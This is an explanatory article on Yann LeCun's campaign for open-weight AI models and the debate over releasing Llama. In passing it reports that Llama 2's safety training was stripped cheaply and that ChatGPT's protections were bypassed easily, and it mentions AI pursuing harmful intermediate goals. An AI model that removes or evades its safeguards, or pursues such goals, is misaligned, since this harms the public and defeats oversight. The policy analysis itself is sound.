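# Yann LeCun's campaign for open AI models in international governance, 2023 to 2025

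## LeCun, Meta's Llama models and the forums where open release was debated

Yann LeCun, a French-born computer scientist, campaigned between 2023 and 2025 for open AI models, which anyone may download, run and change. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was releasing such models itself. He argued before legislators, at summits and at the United Nations that powerful models should be free to download and that law should not hinder their release. His opponents, including two of his oldest colleagues, held that a sufficiently capable model could do great harm in the wrong hands and that nobody could recall it once it was released. Governments were writing their first AI laws and declarations in those years, so the dispute had practical consequences.

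LeCun took his doctorate in Paris in 1987, then became a postdoctoral researcher under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. According to ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?*, the two became lifelong friends. In 1988 he joined AT&T Bell Laboratories, where he developed convolutional neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which its makers tune by running examples through it. A convolutional network applies the same small group of numbers at every position in an image, so it can recognise a shape wherever it appears. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told a US Senate committee that the method had become dominant in image understanding, from driving assistance to medical scans. Yoshua Bengio, later a professor in Montreal, worked with him at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, according to GeekWire. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept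 working on neural networks through years of little interest in the subject, and in March 2019 they received the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work that made such networks practical.

LeCun became a professor at New York University in 2003 and kept his chair after joining Facebook in 2013 to set up FAIR, its AI research lab. He ran FAIR until 2018 and then became chief AI scientist, a title he held until he left in 2025, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*. He told the senators that he set research directions and advised on AI strategy but did not develop products or policies. This distinction was real but limited, because the university professor and prize-winner his audiences heard was also a senior employee of a firm with a commercial interest in whether models were released openly.

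### What a person can do with downloaded weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program, the architecture, and billions of numbers, the weights. The program multiplies and adds these numbers to turn text into a prediction of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To set the weights, developers start from arbitrary values, run text through the program, compare its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes training on two trillion tokens in batches of four million, or about 500,000 rounds of adjustment.

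Training a large language model costs far more than copying one. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that training its largest model, with 65 billion weights, took about 21 days on 2,048 specialised processors, or roughly a million processor-hours. The version with 13 billion weights runs on a single processor and outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most of the paper's tests. Stored at two bytes per weight, it fills about 26 gigabytes. Anyone who obtains that file can use the model without repeating the training.

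Users of a closed model send text to the developer's servers and receive text back, but they never get the model file. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper that opposes open release of the most capable systems, lists what a developer can do as host: monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, update safeguards, cut off a customer and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can compress it for cheaper hardware, combine it with other models, build it into an agent that uses software tools, and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge.

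Anyone who holds the model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to fit it to a purpose. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2, which only continues text, to make the chatbot Llama 2-Chat. Its researchers first trained the model on sample conversations and then adjusted it towards the answers that human raters preferred. In one sample conversation, the model declines to insult a user with swear words. Such refusals are stored in the weights, so a person who holds the weights can remove them with further training. Some closed services also offer fine-tuning, but the maker sets the terms and can stop it.

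The same freedom lets a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside company, and lets a developer adapt one to a language that the large firms neglect. OECD's *AI openness* lists both as benefits. Researchers can also see the probability that the model assigns to every possible next token, which *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes in its definition of an open-weight model. But the company that releases a model's weights cannot take them back, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls the release "irreversible".

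### From closed service to open source

There are several steps between a secret model and a fully public one. The table follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review that Bengio chairs. The example of a fully open model comes from its predecessor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
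| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular application | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the maker's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it on one's own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | Download weights, training data and code, with no limits on use | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

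Most of the political argument concerned the release of model weights, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are open. Meta and LeCun, however, usually spoke of "open source", which has an established meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative (2024), the non-profit that maintains that meaning, published version 1.0 of a definition for AI on 28 October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

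The requirement about data is a compromise. A developer must share all the data it legally can, but it may withhold the rest, such as medical records, if it describes that data in detail. Some critics wanted all training data made public, arguing that nobody could otherwise reproduce or properly audit a model. The Open Source Initiative replied in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. A model can therefore qualify as open source and still fall short of the last row of the table.

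Llama 2 does not meet the definition on either data or licence. Meta's researchers itemised the sources of Llama 1's training data: 67% from the web archive CommonCrawl, 15% from a filtered version of similar material, 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, and small shares from scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. For Llama 2, which had a more generous licence, they said only that they used a new mix of publicly available online data.

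Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* contains three restrictions that ordinary open-source licences lack. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse. This affects only a handful of giant firms. The licence also forbids using Llama 2 or its output to improve a competing language model, which constrains the researchers and start-ups that open release was supposed to help. Finally, an attached policy bans whole fields of use, including military applications, the operation of critical infrastructure, and regulated drugs.

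The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* objected that the licence discriminates between users and between fields of activity, which the organisation's definition of open source software had long forbidden. Volunteers later tested its definition of open source AI on existing models. Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit laboratories, passed, while Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Grok failed. The organisation does not treat those results as certifications. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reported that Meta rejected the definition on the day it appeared. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* accused the company of "open washing" and asked the organisation's supporters to press LeCun and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to change the terms.

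Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, took a milder view, telling Fortune (2023) that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was still a far more open release. That seems a fair description. The G7 countries' digital ministers have since proposed reserving "open weights" for models under unrestricted licences and using "weights available" for the rest. Llama 2's licence puts it in the second group, although most writing on the subject, including the safety report, calls the Llama models open-weight. The label also mattered legally, because the EU's AI Act came to grant exemptions to models under free and open-source licences.

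### The Llama releases of 2023

Meta at first restricted access to Llama. In *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February 2023, it offered the model under a non-commercial licence and said it would grant access case by case to academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society. It gave the prevention of misuse as one reason for the restriction. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, and the weights spread through file-sharing networks. Meta did not deny the leak, and it stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also appears to have sent takedown requests on copyright grounds, as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported, though these could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

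In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta should have foreseen the leak and seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They noted that LLaMA would write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son in need of money, while OpenAI's ChatGPT refused. The comparison is of limited value because ChatGPT was a heavily fine-tuned product and LLaMA was a research model without comparable safety training. Their other complaint, which does not depend on this comparison, was that a company can repair a centralised model after people abuse it, whereas a leaked one stays available as it is. The senators also granted that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few corporations from dominating the field, and observed that Meta's own chief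 AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after that letter, Meta released Llama 2 to the public, free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Meta, 2023). Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to Llama 1. It also argued that openness was safer, because thousands of outside developers could test the models and help fix the problems they found. Meta did its own testing before the release and held back one of the four sizes, with 34 billion weights, because its staff had not had time to test it sufficiently for harmful behaviour.

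Llama 2 was a good model but not a frontier one. On a broad multiple-choice exam, its largest version scored 68.9, compared with 70.0 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 86.4 for OpenAI's newer GPT-4. The gap was wider on a programming test, where Llama 2 scored 29.9, GPT-3.5 48.1 and GPT-4 67.0. People who worried about open release in 2023 could therefore accept that Llama 2 was tolerable and still object to the precedent, because each later version would be stronger and Meta had not said at what level of ability it would stop releasing models openly.

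### The three prize-winners divide

By then Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were disagreeing publicly. Bengio had signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a pause in building larger AI systems, and Hinton left Google that spring so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, that called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that LeCun was the only one of the three researchers who had not signed.

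The statement did not explain how extinction might happen. Bengio had offered an explanation shortly before, and DW summarised the four routes he described. A malicious person might order an AI to do harm, people might specify a goal badly, an AI might adopt intermediate goals of its own that do too much harm to humans, or competition among AIs might favour those that act selfishly. Open weights bear most directly on the first route, because a host can refuse to serve malicious users but cannot stop them from running a downloaded model.

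LeCun disputed that such systems were near. In his Senate testimony that September, he admitted that the performance of language models had surprised him, but he judged even the best of them "quite far from approximating human intelligence". He pointed out that a child readily learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, and that no robot could yet do the same. The following year, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of a threat to humanity was "complete BS".

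The statement did not address open release, but those who signed and those who did not were largely divided on it. The companies whose heads signed kept their strongest models closed, while the large company that stayed away published its weights. The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted this coincidence the same day. Each side could suspect the other of taking a position that suited its business model. That suspicion does not fit Hinton, who had just left his job at Google, or Bengio, who led an academic institute.

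The dispute soon moved to governments. Model weights can be copied across borders as easily as any other file, so a country that restricts their release gains little if developers elsewhere publish theirs. Rules on release also have to take effect before publication, because no authority can recall a model afterward. Four forums took up the issue over the next two years.

| Date | Forum | Event |
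|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to August 2024 | Brussels | The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the AI Act, agree on it in December 2023 and bring it into force on 1 August 2024 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit; LeCun signs a joint statement in favour of openness, which Mozilla publishes on 31 October |
| 19 December 2024 | UN Security Council, New York | LeCun briefs the Council on AI |
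| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France and India chair the AI Action Summit |

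## LeCun's argument for open models

LeCun made his case for open models over several appearances and interviews. He testified before the US Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September 2023, spoke to the Financial Times that October and to TIME in January 2024, and talked at length with the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024. Five premises recur in these statements, and most of them are reasons to want open models. The argument that a company can safely publish a very capable model depends mainly on his claims about danger, which are the weakest part of his case.

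### What he asked of legislators

Late in the Senate hearing, Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, said he was "not entirely sure" what LeCun was proposing, and asked whether he wanted the law to require open release or merely thought developers should prefer it. According to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), LeCun replied that openness should "certainly not be mandated" and "should not be regulated out of existence". He meant this for base models, the general models that companies adapt into products, and was content for the products to stay closed. In his written testimony, he also conceded that not "every model can or should be open sourced".

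On a narrow reading, LeCun was asking only that companies such as Meta stay free to publish base models. To agree in 2023, a senator needed to believe only that models like Llama 2 were safe to publish. But in the same answer, LeCun disputed the view that AI will one day be too dangerous to release, saying that openness is "the way to make the technology safe". This second claim covers models that nobody had yet built, and it needs much more support than the first.

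### AI assistants and the need for many of them

LeCun expected people to ask AI assistants instead of using search engines, perhaps through glasses that see what the wearer sees. "Everyone’s interaction with the digital world will be mediated by AI systems," he told the Financial Times. Whoever controlled the assistants would have great influence over what people read and believe.

LeCun did not think better engineering could make an assistant neutral. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he argued that a company that tunes its model to avoid offending one group will seem biased to another, so the only remedy is many assistants with different leanings, just as democracies have many newspapers. Only a few companies can afford to train a base model properly, but if some of them publish their models, anyone else can fine-tune a copy. LeCun mentioned a founder of the Indian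 company Infosys, who was funding a version of Llama 2 that works in all 22 of India's official languages, and a former colleague who wanted to bring medical information to people in Senegal in their own languages. He also said the French government would not accept three companies on the American west coast controlling its citizens' "digital diet".

LeCun also told TIME that no company could have written Wikipedia by itself, and that an AI assistant for the whole world would likewise need help from people everywhere. He said they would contribute to an open platform but would not work for free on a proprietary one.

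Robert Wright, a journalist who thought little of LeCun's views on risk, called this "a pretty strong argument" in *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief* (2024). It is probably the best part of LeCun's case. But it supports having many providers, and unrestricted release of every model is only one way to get them. Competition among closed companies would give some variety, and so would services that let customers fine-tune a model on the maker's machines. Companies could also publish good models while holding back the best. The Indian project used Llama 2, which was well behind GPT-4, so a rule that withheld only models stronger than GPT-4 would not have affected it.

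LeCun could reply that people will want the best assistant available, so if the best ones are all closed, a few companies will control what most people read, even if others are available. That seems right, and it means that keeping models closed does harm. But a legislator would still have to weigh that harm against the danger of releasing them, which the argument doesn't address.

### The comparison with Linux and the internet

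Much of the software that runs the internet is open source, meaning that anyone may read, change and copy it. Examples include Linux, the operating system on most of the machines behind websites and cloud services, and Apache, a program that sends web pages to browsers. In his written testimony, LeCun traced the practice back to the 1950s and 1960s, when universities and corporate laboratories shared most of their code and firms such as IBM set up user groups to exchange it. He told the senators that internet infrastructure first ran on commercial products, and that open platforms then "won because they are more secure, easier to customize, safer".

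He expected AI to go the same way. He argued that a base model is a kind of infrastructure, because it is of little use until someone adapts it to a particular task, and that an industry can only grow on a common platform if the platform is open. He therefore expected open base models to prevail if the law didn't restrict them. The same reasoning supports an economic argument, since a start-up can download an open model instead of spending millions to train its own.

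LeCun's own account of how base models are trained weakens the forecast. Linux grew through many small contributions, and no single company could take it back. A base model requires one very expensive training run, which LeCun says only a few companies can carry out. An open base model therefore exists because one of those companies chose to release it. The company may not release the next one, so the history of Linux doesn't guarantee a supply of new open models.

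Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who testified beside LeCun, doubted that the comparison fitted the strongest models. He agreed that openness had helped to spread the internet's protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, but was "less convinced" about "specific, powerful models that might not be as close to this infrastructure layer". Ding preferred OpenAI's arrangement for ChatGPT, where researchers can experiment through the company's interface while the company sets rules on use, including one that shut out developers in China.

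LeCun also presented openness as a way for the United States to stay ahead. American companies, he argued, would improve published models faster than adversaries could obtain and exploit them. He thought open platforms would extend the advantage Silicon Valley already had because information moves quickly there. When Senator James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, asked about Alibaba, LeCun confirmed that the Chinese company was offering Llama 2 through its cloud service outside China. This is consistent with his argument, which requires only that Americans gain more from open models than their rivals do, but he gave the senators no way to tell whether they would.

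The patriotic version of his argument is also in tension with what he said to Fridman. He told the Senate he wanted the basic models to come from America and "represent and share our values", but on the podcast he warned against leaving the world's knowledge to a few companies on the west coast. Fine-tuning partly reconciles the two positions, because an Indian or French team can change how an American model behaves, but the team still starts from a model whose training data somebody else chose.

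### Public scrutiny and the limits of a patch

LeCun argued that openness improves security because it gives more people "the power to access and test state-of-the-art technology". Outsiders find and report weaknesses, and an open community repairs them in public. This premise supports his broader claim that an open model will be better engineered than a closed one of similar ability.

His evidence was the release of Llama 2. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, asked whether the safety team at Meta, or at any other developer, could really know if publishing a system was a good idea. LeCun answered with a description of the process:

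- Meta's staff removed the most toxic material from the training data.
- A group separate from the model's designers spent thousands of hours on red-teaming, which means trying to make a system produce dangerous or offensive output.
- Hackers who look for flaws in order to get them fixed attacked the model at DefCon, a security conference, and Meta fine-tuned it to correct what the tests had found.
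- After the release, Meta offered rewards to people who reported further weaknesses.

LeCun said that since then feedback had been arriving "absolutely all the time". But most of the steps he listed came before publication, and a company that keeps its model closed can take all of them, including offering rewards. The public release added many more testers, who could also look inside the model. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, thought this was a fair point in favour of openness. He noted that users had bypassed ChatGPT's protections with very little effort and that a crowd of friendly hackers might have caught such problems.

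The comparison with Linux fails when the person running a model does not want its faults fixed. A flaw in Linux usually harms the person who runs it. If an intruder could use it to steal a company's data, the company will gladly install the repair as soon as the maintainers publish one. Similarly, a hospital whose model invents drug doses will want a better version, and outside testers can help produce it. With misuse, however, the person running the model is the one doing the harm. A fraudster whose copy of Llama writes convincing begging letters does not consider that a fault and will not install an update that prevents it.

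Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) had made this complaint to Zuckerberg about the leaked LLaMA, which nobody could withdraw. LeCun's argument that an open community repairs models does not answer it, because a repair reaches only the next version and the copies of people who want it.

LeCun might fairly have answered that nobody can recall Linux either, and that criminals use it too. Governments accept this because an operating system adds little to what a criminal can already do. The comparison therefore works for models that also add little, but whether it works for stronger ones depends on how dangerous they are.

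### Weak systems now, obedient ones later

LeCun's first argument about danger concerned existing systems. "There's certainly no existential risk with current AI systems," he told TIME in 2023. He said open models that generate text had been available for several years without the mass disinformation, cyberattacks or engineered diseases that people had predicted from them. He also described this record to the senators.

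In January 2024 he cited a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which in his summary had found that current models did not make it easier to plan a biological attack. The reason, he said, was that such models mostly repeat what they have read in public sources, so an attacker could get the same information from Google. On Fridman's podcast he added that instructions are only a small part of making a weapon. Someone could hand you a precise recipe for a rocket engine, and even with 50 experienced engineers you would blow up a dozen before one worked. (A later section examines the evidence on harm.)

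LeCun accepted that machines would one day surpass people in most domains, but the other half of his argument is a prediction that, as he told the Financial Times, "they will be under our control". He did not expect this of language models, and told Fridman that critics who say such models are not controllable are "right".

LeCun wanted to replace models that produce one token after another with what he called objective-driven AI, which would look for the answer or plan that best satisfies an objective. The objective would include both the task and guardrails, such as obeying humans and not hurting them, and the system would be built so that it could not produce an output that violated the guardrails. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* describes the design for such a machine that LeCun presented in 2022. It has six modules, including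 a model of the world and a module that calculates the cost of a course of action, and many questions about it were still open. LeCun told the senators that progress would probably come over the next decade and that he could not say exactly when these systems would appear.

LeCun's case for unrestricted release depends on this premise. If current models are harmless and future ones will be obedient, a government has no safety reason to stop anyone from publishing them. The premise about assistants is a reason to want many providers, and the one about scrutiny is a reason to want outside testing, but a legislator could accept both and still ask Meta to hold back its most capable model.

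Meta was publishing language models, the kind that LeCun called uncontrollable, so his argument implied that they were safe only because they were weak.

Obedient AI also poses a risk because it obeys whoever runs it. LeCun's guardrails mainly address the fear that an AI might act against human wishes. They would also restrain a malicious owner, but only if the owner could not remove them. The developer of a closed model can prevent that, but a downloaded model's guardrails sit on the owner's computer with the weights, and an owner who can rewrite the software can presumably delete a line that forbids harm. LeCun told Fridman that "we can put guardrails in open source systems" and that communities would then add their own. He did not explain what would stop someone from removing them.

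In a January 2024 interview for TIME, Billy Perrigo asked LeCun what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate gave that goal to an AI. "Then, again, it's my good AI against your bad AI," LeCun replied, and he compared the good ones to the police. Perrigo objected that the police have a monopoly on force, which they would not have in a world of open models. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere. "And that's going well?" Perrigo asked, and LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI. He may well have been right in 2024, but that does not show that arming everyone is a good way to keep order.

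### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun argued that defenders would prevail over people who misused open models. He told the Senate that well-meaning people outnumber malicious ones and have better education and more resources. He also pointed to social networks, which had developed countermeasures that relied heavily on AI against election interference, terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse. On the podcast he imagined Vladimir Putin's AI trying to persuade every American voter. He said it would never reach them because its messages would have to go through their AI assistants, which would be equally clever and would filter them out like spam.

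This is plausible for spam and propaganda, which have to pass through a channel that the defender can filter. It is less plausible for a disease, which an AI assistant cannot filter out. Better AI might help to develop a vaccine, but people would fall ill while doctors tested and distributed it. TIME had asked LeCun about the possibility that attack is easier than defence. He replied that current systems could not help with bioweapons, and that society should open the technology up so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind".

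It is not obvious how openness keeps attackers behind defenders. LeCun told Fridman that breakthroughs spread very quickly in any case, and said others had reproduced AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, within three months. That is a good argument against relying on secrecy for long, but it also implies that nobody stays far ahead for long. When a company publishes a model's weights, attackers get them on the same day as everyone else. The defenders' lead would then have to come from their numbers, money and skill, and whether those are enough depends on the kind of attack.

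LeCun often answered his critics as though they all feared a machine takeover. Wright quotes a post in which he wrote that the "only" reason people worried about AI risk was "the myth of the 'hard take-off'", the idea that a superintelligent system would doom humanity the moment someone switched it on. Wright objected that many opponents of open release worry about more ordinary disasters. Terrorists might use a model to make a pathogen or bring down the financial system, or someone careless might set off a crisis. None of these requires a machine that wants power, so LeCun's frequent point that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate does not address them. Perrigo, who called himself agnostic about extinction, similarly commented after the interview that "AIs don’t have to be superintelligent to be dangerous".

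### Regulating applications and leaving research alone

The last premise is that any regulation should apply to AI products rather than to research and development. "Regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive," LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023. He thought that the large companies calling for regulation suffered from a "superiority complex" and wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that would protect them from competitors. When Warner asked the panel whether the public should trust companies to test their own systems, LeCun said "that's why we have regulations", and mentioned driver-assistance systems and software that analyses medical images. Warner remarked that LeCun still seemed to be leaving the decision to the companies.

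From this LeCun concluded that governments should not license base models or restrict their release. The distinction is familiar and sensible, since a model that drafts advertisements and a model that reads X-rays need different rules even if both started from the same weights. It is less clear whether open release belongs with research or with products. LeCun treated it as part of research, which is natural for a scientific paper or for the first LLaMA, whose release was restricted. But Llama 2 had a commercial licence, and by LeCun's count people had downloaded it millions of times by March 2024, which in most industries would count as putting a product on the market.

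Rules on applications also require someone to regulate. A regulator can inspect a hospital or carmaker that builds a product on Llama, but not a person who sells no product and runs a downloaded copy at home to write fraudulent messages. Criminal law applies to that person, but usually after the harm. That may be good enough for fraud, and societies deal with most crime that way, but it would not be good enough for a pandemic. The premise about law therefore also depends on the claim that models add little danger.

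LeCun's formal testimony was milder than his interviews. In the testimony, he welcomed work with regulators on "appropriate transparency requirements, red teaming standards, and safety mitigations", and praised the voluntary commitments Meta and other companies had made to the White House. Red-teaming standards apply to a model during its development, yet a month later he called regulating development counterproductive. Perhaps he would have distinguished agreed standards from binding law, or perhaps the testimony reflected Meta's position more than his own. He told TIME in 2023 that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent".

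### Whether he named a point at which to stop

LeCun argued that open models are needed because everyone will one day depend on AI assistants that may be smarter than they are. But he argued that openness is safe because models like Llama 2 and GPT-4 could not reason or plan. That claim can justify publishing those models, but it cannot by itself support a permanent rule, because it would have to be checked again with each new release.

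LeCun partly acknowledged this. After dismissing the fear of bioweapons in the TIME interview, he said that "future systems are a different story" and that they called for an analysis of risks and benefits. His comparison with aviation suggests the same. He told the Financial Times that regulating leading AI models in 2023 would be like regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. Governments regulated jets once they existed, and today they approve a new design before it carries passengers. They can also ground every aircraft of a type after a crash, but nobody can withdraw every copy of a downloaded model. LeCun often said that decades of patient engineering had made jet engines safe, and TIME's editors added a note to one such passage saying that the trial and error involved had killed thousands of passengers.

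An argument of this form needs a point at which it would favor withholding a model's weights. LeCun named no capability that would justify withholding them in his Senate testimony and answers or in his interviews with the Financial Times, TIME and Fridman. He conceded that not every model should be open but gave no criterion for deciding which, and his next sentence, about a role for both proprietary and open models, suggests that he was thinking of commercial choices. In his reply to Heinrich about Llama 2, he listed the tests Meta had run but did not say what result would have stopped the release. TIME asked him whether Meta's approach would remain appropriate as its models neared human-level intelligence. "The first-order answer is yes," he said, and then talked about the need for diverse assistants.

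LeCun came closest to accepting a risk threshold on Lex Fridman's podcast, when Fridman suggested that a reasonable one for bioweapons might be whether a model makes the task any easier than a search engine does. LeCun said "Right" and replied that a growing number of studies suggested models gave no such help. The test is usable, and it is close to what other writers call marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. LeCun used it only to argue that the models of the time passed, and he did not say what should happen if a later one failed.

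His position had changed little two years later, by which time he had left Meta. *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises evidence he gave to British parliamentarians that January. According to the summary, he urged them to regulate the deployment of AI but not its research and development, because regulating research would "kill open source". He also told them that worrying about superintelligence now was like worrying about turbojets in 1915. When he made the comparison to the Financial Times, he had used 1925.

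## The case for limiting the release of the most capable models

In the autumn of 2023 LeCun addressed a post on Twitter to Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he told them that their "fear-mongering" gave corporate lobbyists ammunition, and that regulating open-source AI would leave a handful of American and Chinese companies in control. In their own statements, none of the three calls for stopping open AI altogether, though LeCun's post could give that impression. Their positions also differ from one another.

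The most detailed case for restriction came the same autumn from a group led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that open-sourcing has so far brought large net benefits for most software and most AI. They worry about future foundation models (LeCun called foundation models "base models") that match or outdo people across a broad range of mental tasks. They argue that some of these could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that developers should not publish those that could, at least at first.

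### Why a mistaken release is hard to correct

The maker of a closed model can still correct a mistake after release, but an open release has no "undo" function, as Seger and colleagues put it. A company that withholds a harmless model for six months deprives people of it for that time and can then publish it, but a later decision can't repair the damage from publishing a dangerous one.

That is a reason to demand more evidence of safety before an open release than before a closed one, but the evidence is hard to get. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to the U.S. Senate with Bengio and Russell on 25 July 2023, a week after Meta released Llama 2. He said that it was not easy to detect everything bad a system could do without first deploying it widely (*Senate Hearing 118-108*). If wide deployment of a closed model reveals a problem, the developer can change or withdraw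 the model, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

Tests before release can also mislead, because they usually examine a model with its safeguards in place, and anyone who holds the weights can remove those. The *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, submitted to a Senate forum in December 2023, notes that researchers had stripped Llama 2 of its protections with little effort and a few hundred dollars. Seger and colleagues want testers to find out what a model can do after someone has tampered with it. Where a safeguard is easy to remove, they think it better that the model never has the dangerous ability. Stability AI did this with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Users could easily disable the first version's filter, so the company removed inappropriate images from the training data for later versions.

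Developers also can no longer see what people do with a model once it is published. "Governments know where uranium is," Bengio wrote in December, and he wanted them to know where the most advanced models are too. Copies of an open model are on countless machines, so nobody can report where they all are or who is using them for what. This also weakens LeCun's argument that open models had been available for years without causing any of the predicted disasters. A disaster would have been visible, but lesser misuse of a downloaded model may leave no trace that leads back to the model.

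People can misuse a released model without paying to train it. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that answering a 750-word prompt with it costs between 0.2 and 6 cents. Some misuse would need very few answers, since an attacker might need to find only one serious flaw in the software that runs a power grid.

LeCun expected defenders to gain more from openness than attackers, as they have with Linux. Seger and colleagues answer this kind of argument with a framework from two other researchers, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who held that the balance depends on five things:

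- whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway;
- how well each side can absorb and apply it;
- how many more people will work on defences once it is public;
- whether an effective fix exists;
- how easily the fix reaches those who need it.

Ordinary software does well on this list. Attackers would probably find the flaws anyway, a patch usually removes a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. AI models do worse, mainly on the last two points. Researchers understand little about how models work internally, so they may be unable to locate a fault, and their fixes tend to be partial. Even law-abiding users may refuse a safety update, because it often removes something the model could do. For example, an artist who wants to produce nudes will keep the old version. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and expect the balance to vary by model.

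If these arguments are right, one dangerous release is enough to cause lasting harm, and a record of safe releases is only limited reassurance. If each of twenty releases independently had a 2% chance of being a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about a third.

The argument has two limits. Nobody can recall Linux either, so irreversibility matters only if the harm is large. Withholding a model also works only for a time, because other developers catch up. Seger and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that by September 2022 a developer could in theory have trained an equally powerful model for $450,000. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Theft and leaks can shorten the delay further, as happened with the first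 LLaMA. Seger and colleagues seem to accept this, since they say that a model too risky to publish today may become safe to publish once society has better defences. Restricting release therefore only delays the risk, and the delay is of little use unless someone builds those defences in the meantime.

### A ban, a threshold or staged release

A legislator could draw three rules from this argument. A ban would stop companies from publishing the weights of large models. A capability threshold would apply only to models above some level of ability. Staged release would let a company publish a model once testing and limited use had revealed no serious danger.

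Hinton came closest to calling for a ban on open-source models. In Toronto in February 2024, he said that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", the chain of electronics shops. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reported this as a call to ban open-source models, and R&D World also describes him as strongly opposed to publishing weights. In that remark he objected only to releasing big models, but he did not say how large a model must be to count as big or name a test that a big model could pass to qualify for release.

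Other critics also compared models to nuclear weapons. Bengio repeated Hinton's question to the senators, asking whether they would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, used the comparison to reject the analogy between models and earlier software, according to Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, although he thought current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk. The comparison isn't much help, because everyone agrees about what a nuclear bomb does but the two sides disagree about how dangerous open models are.

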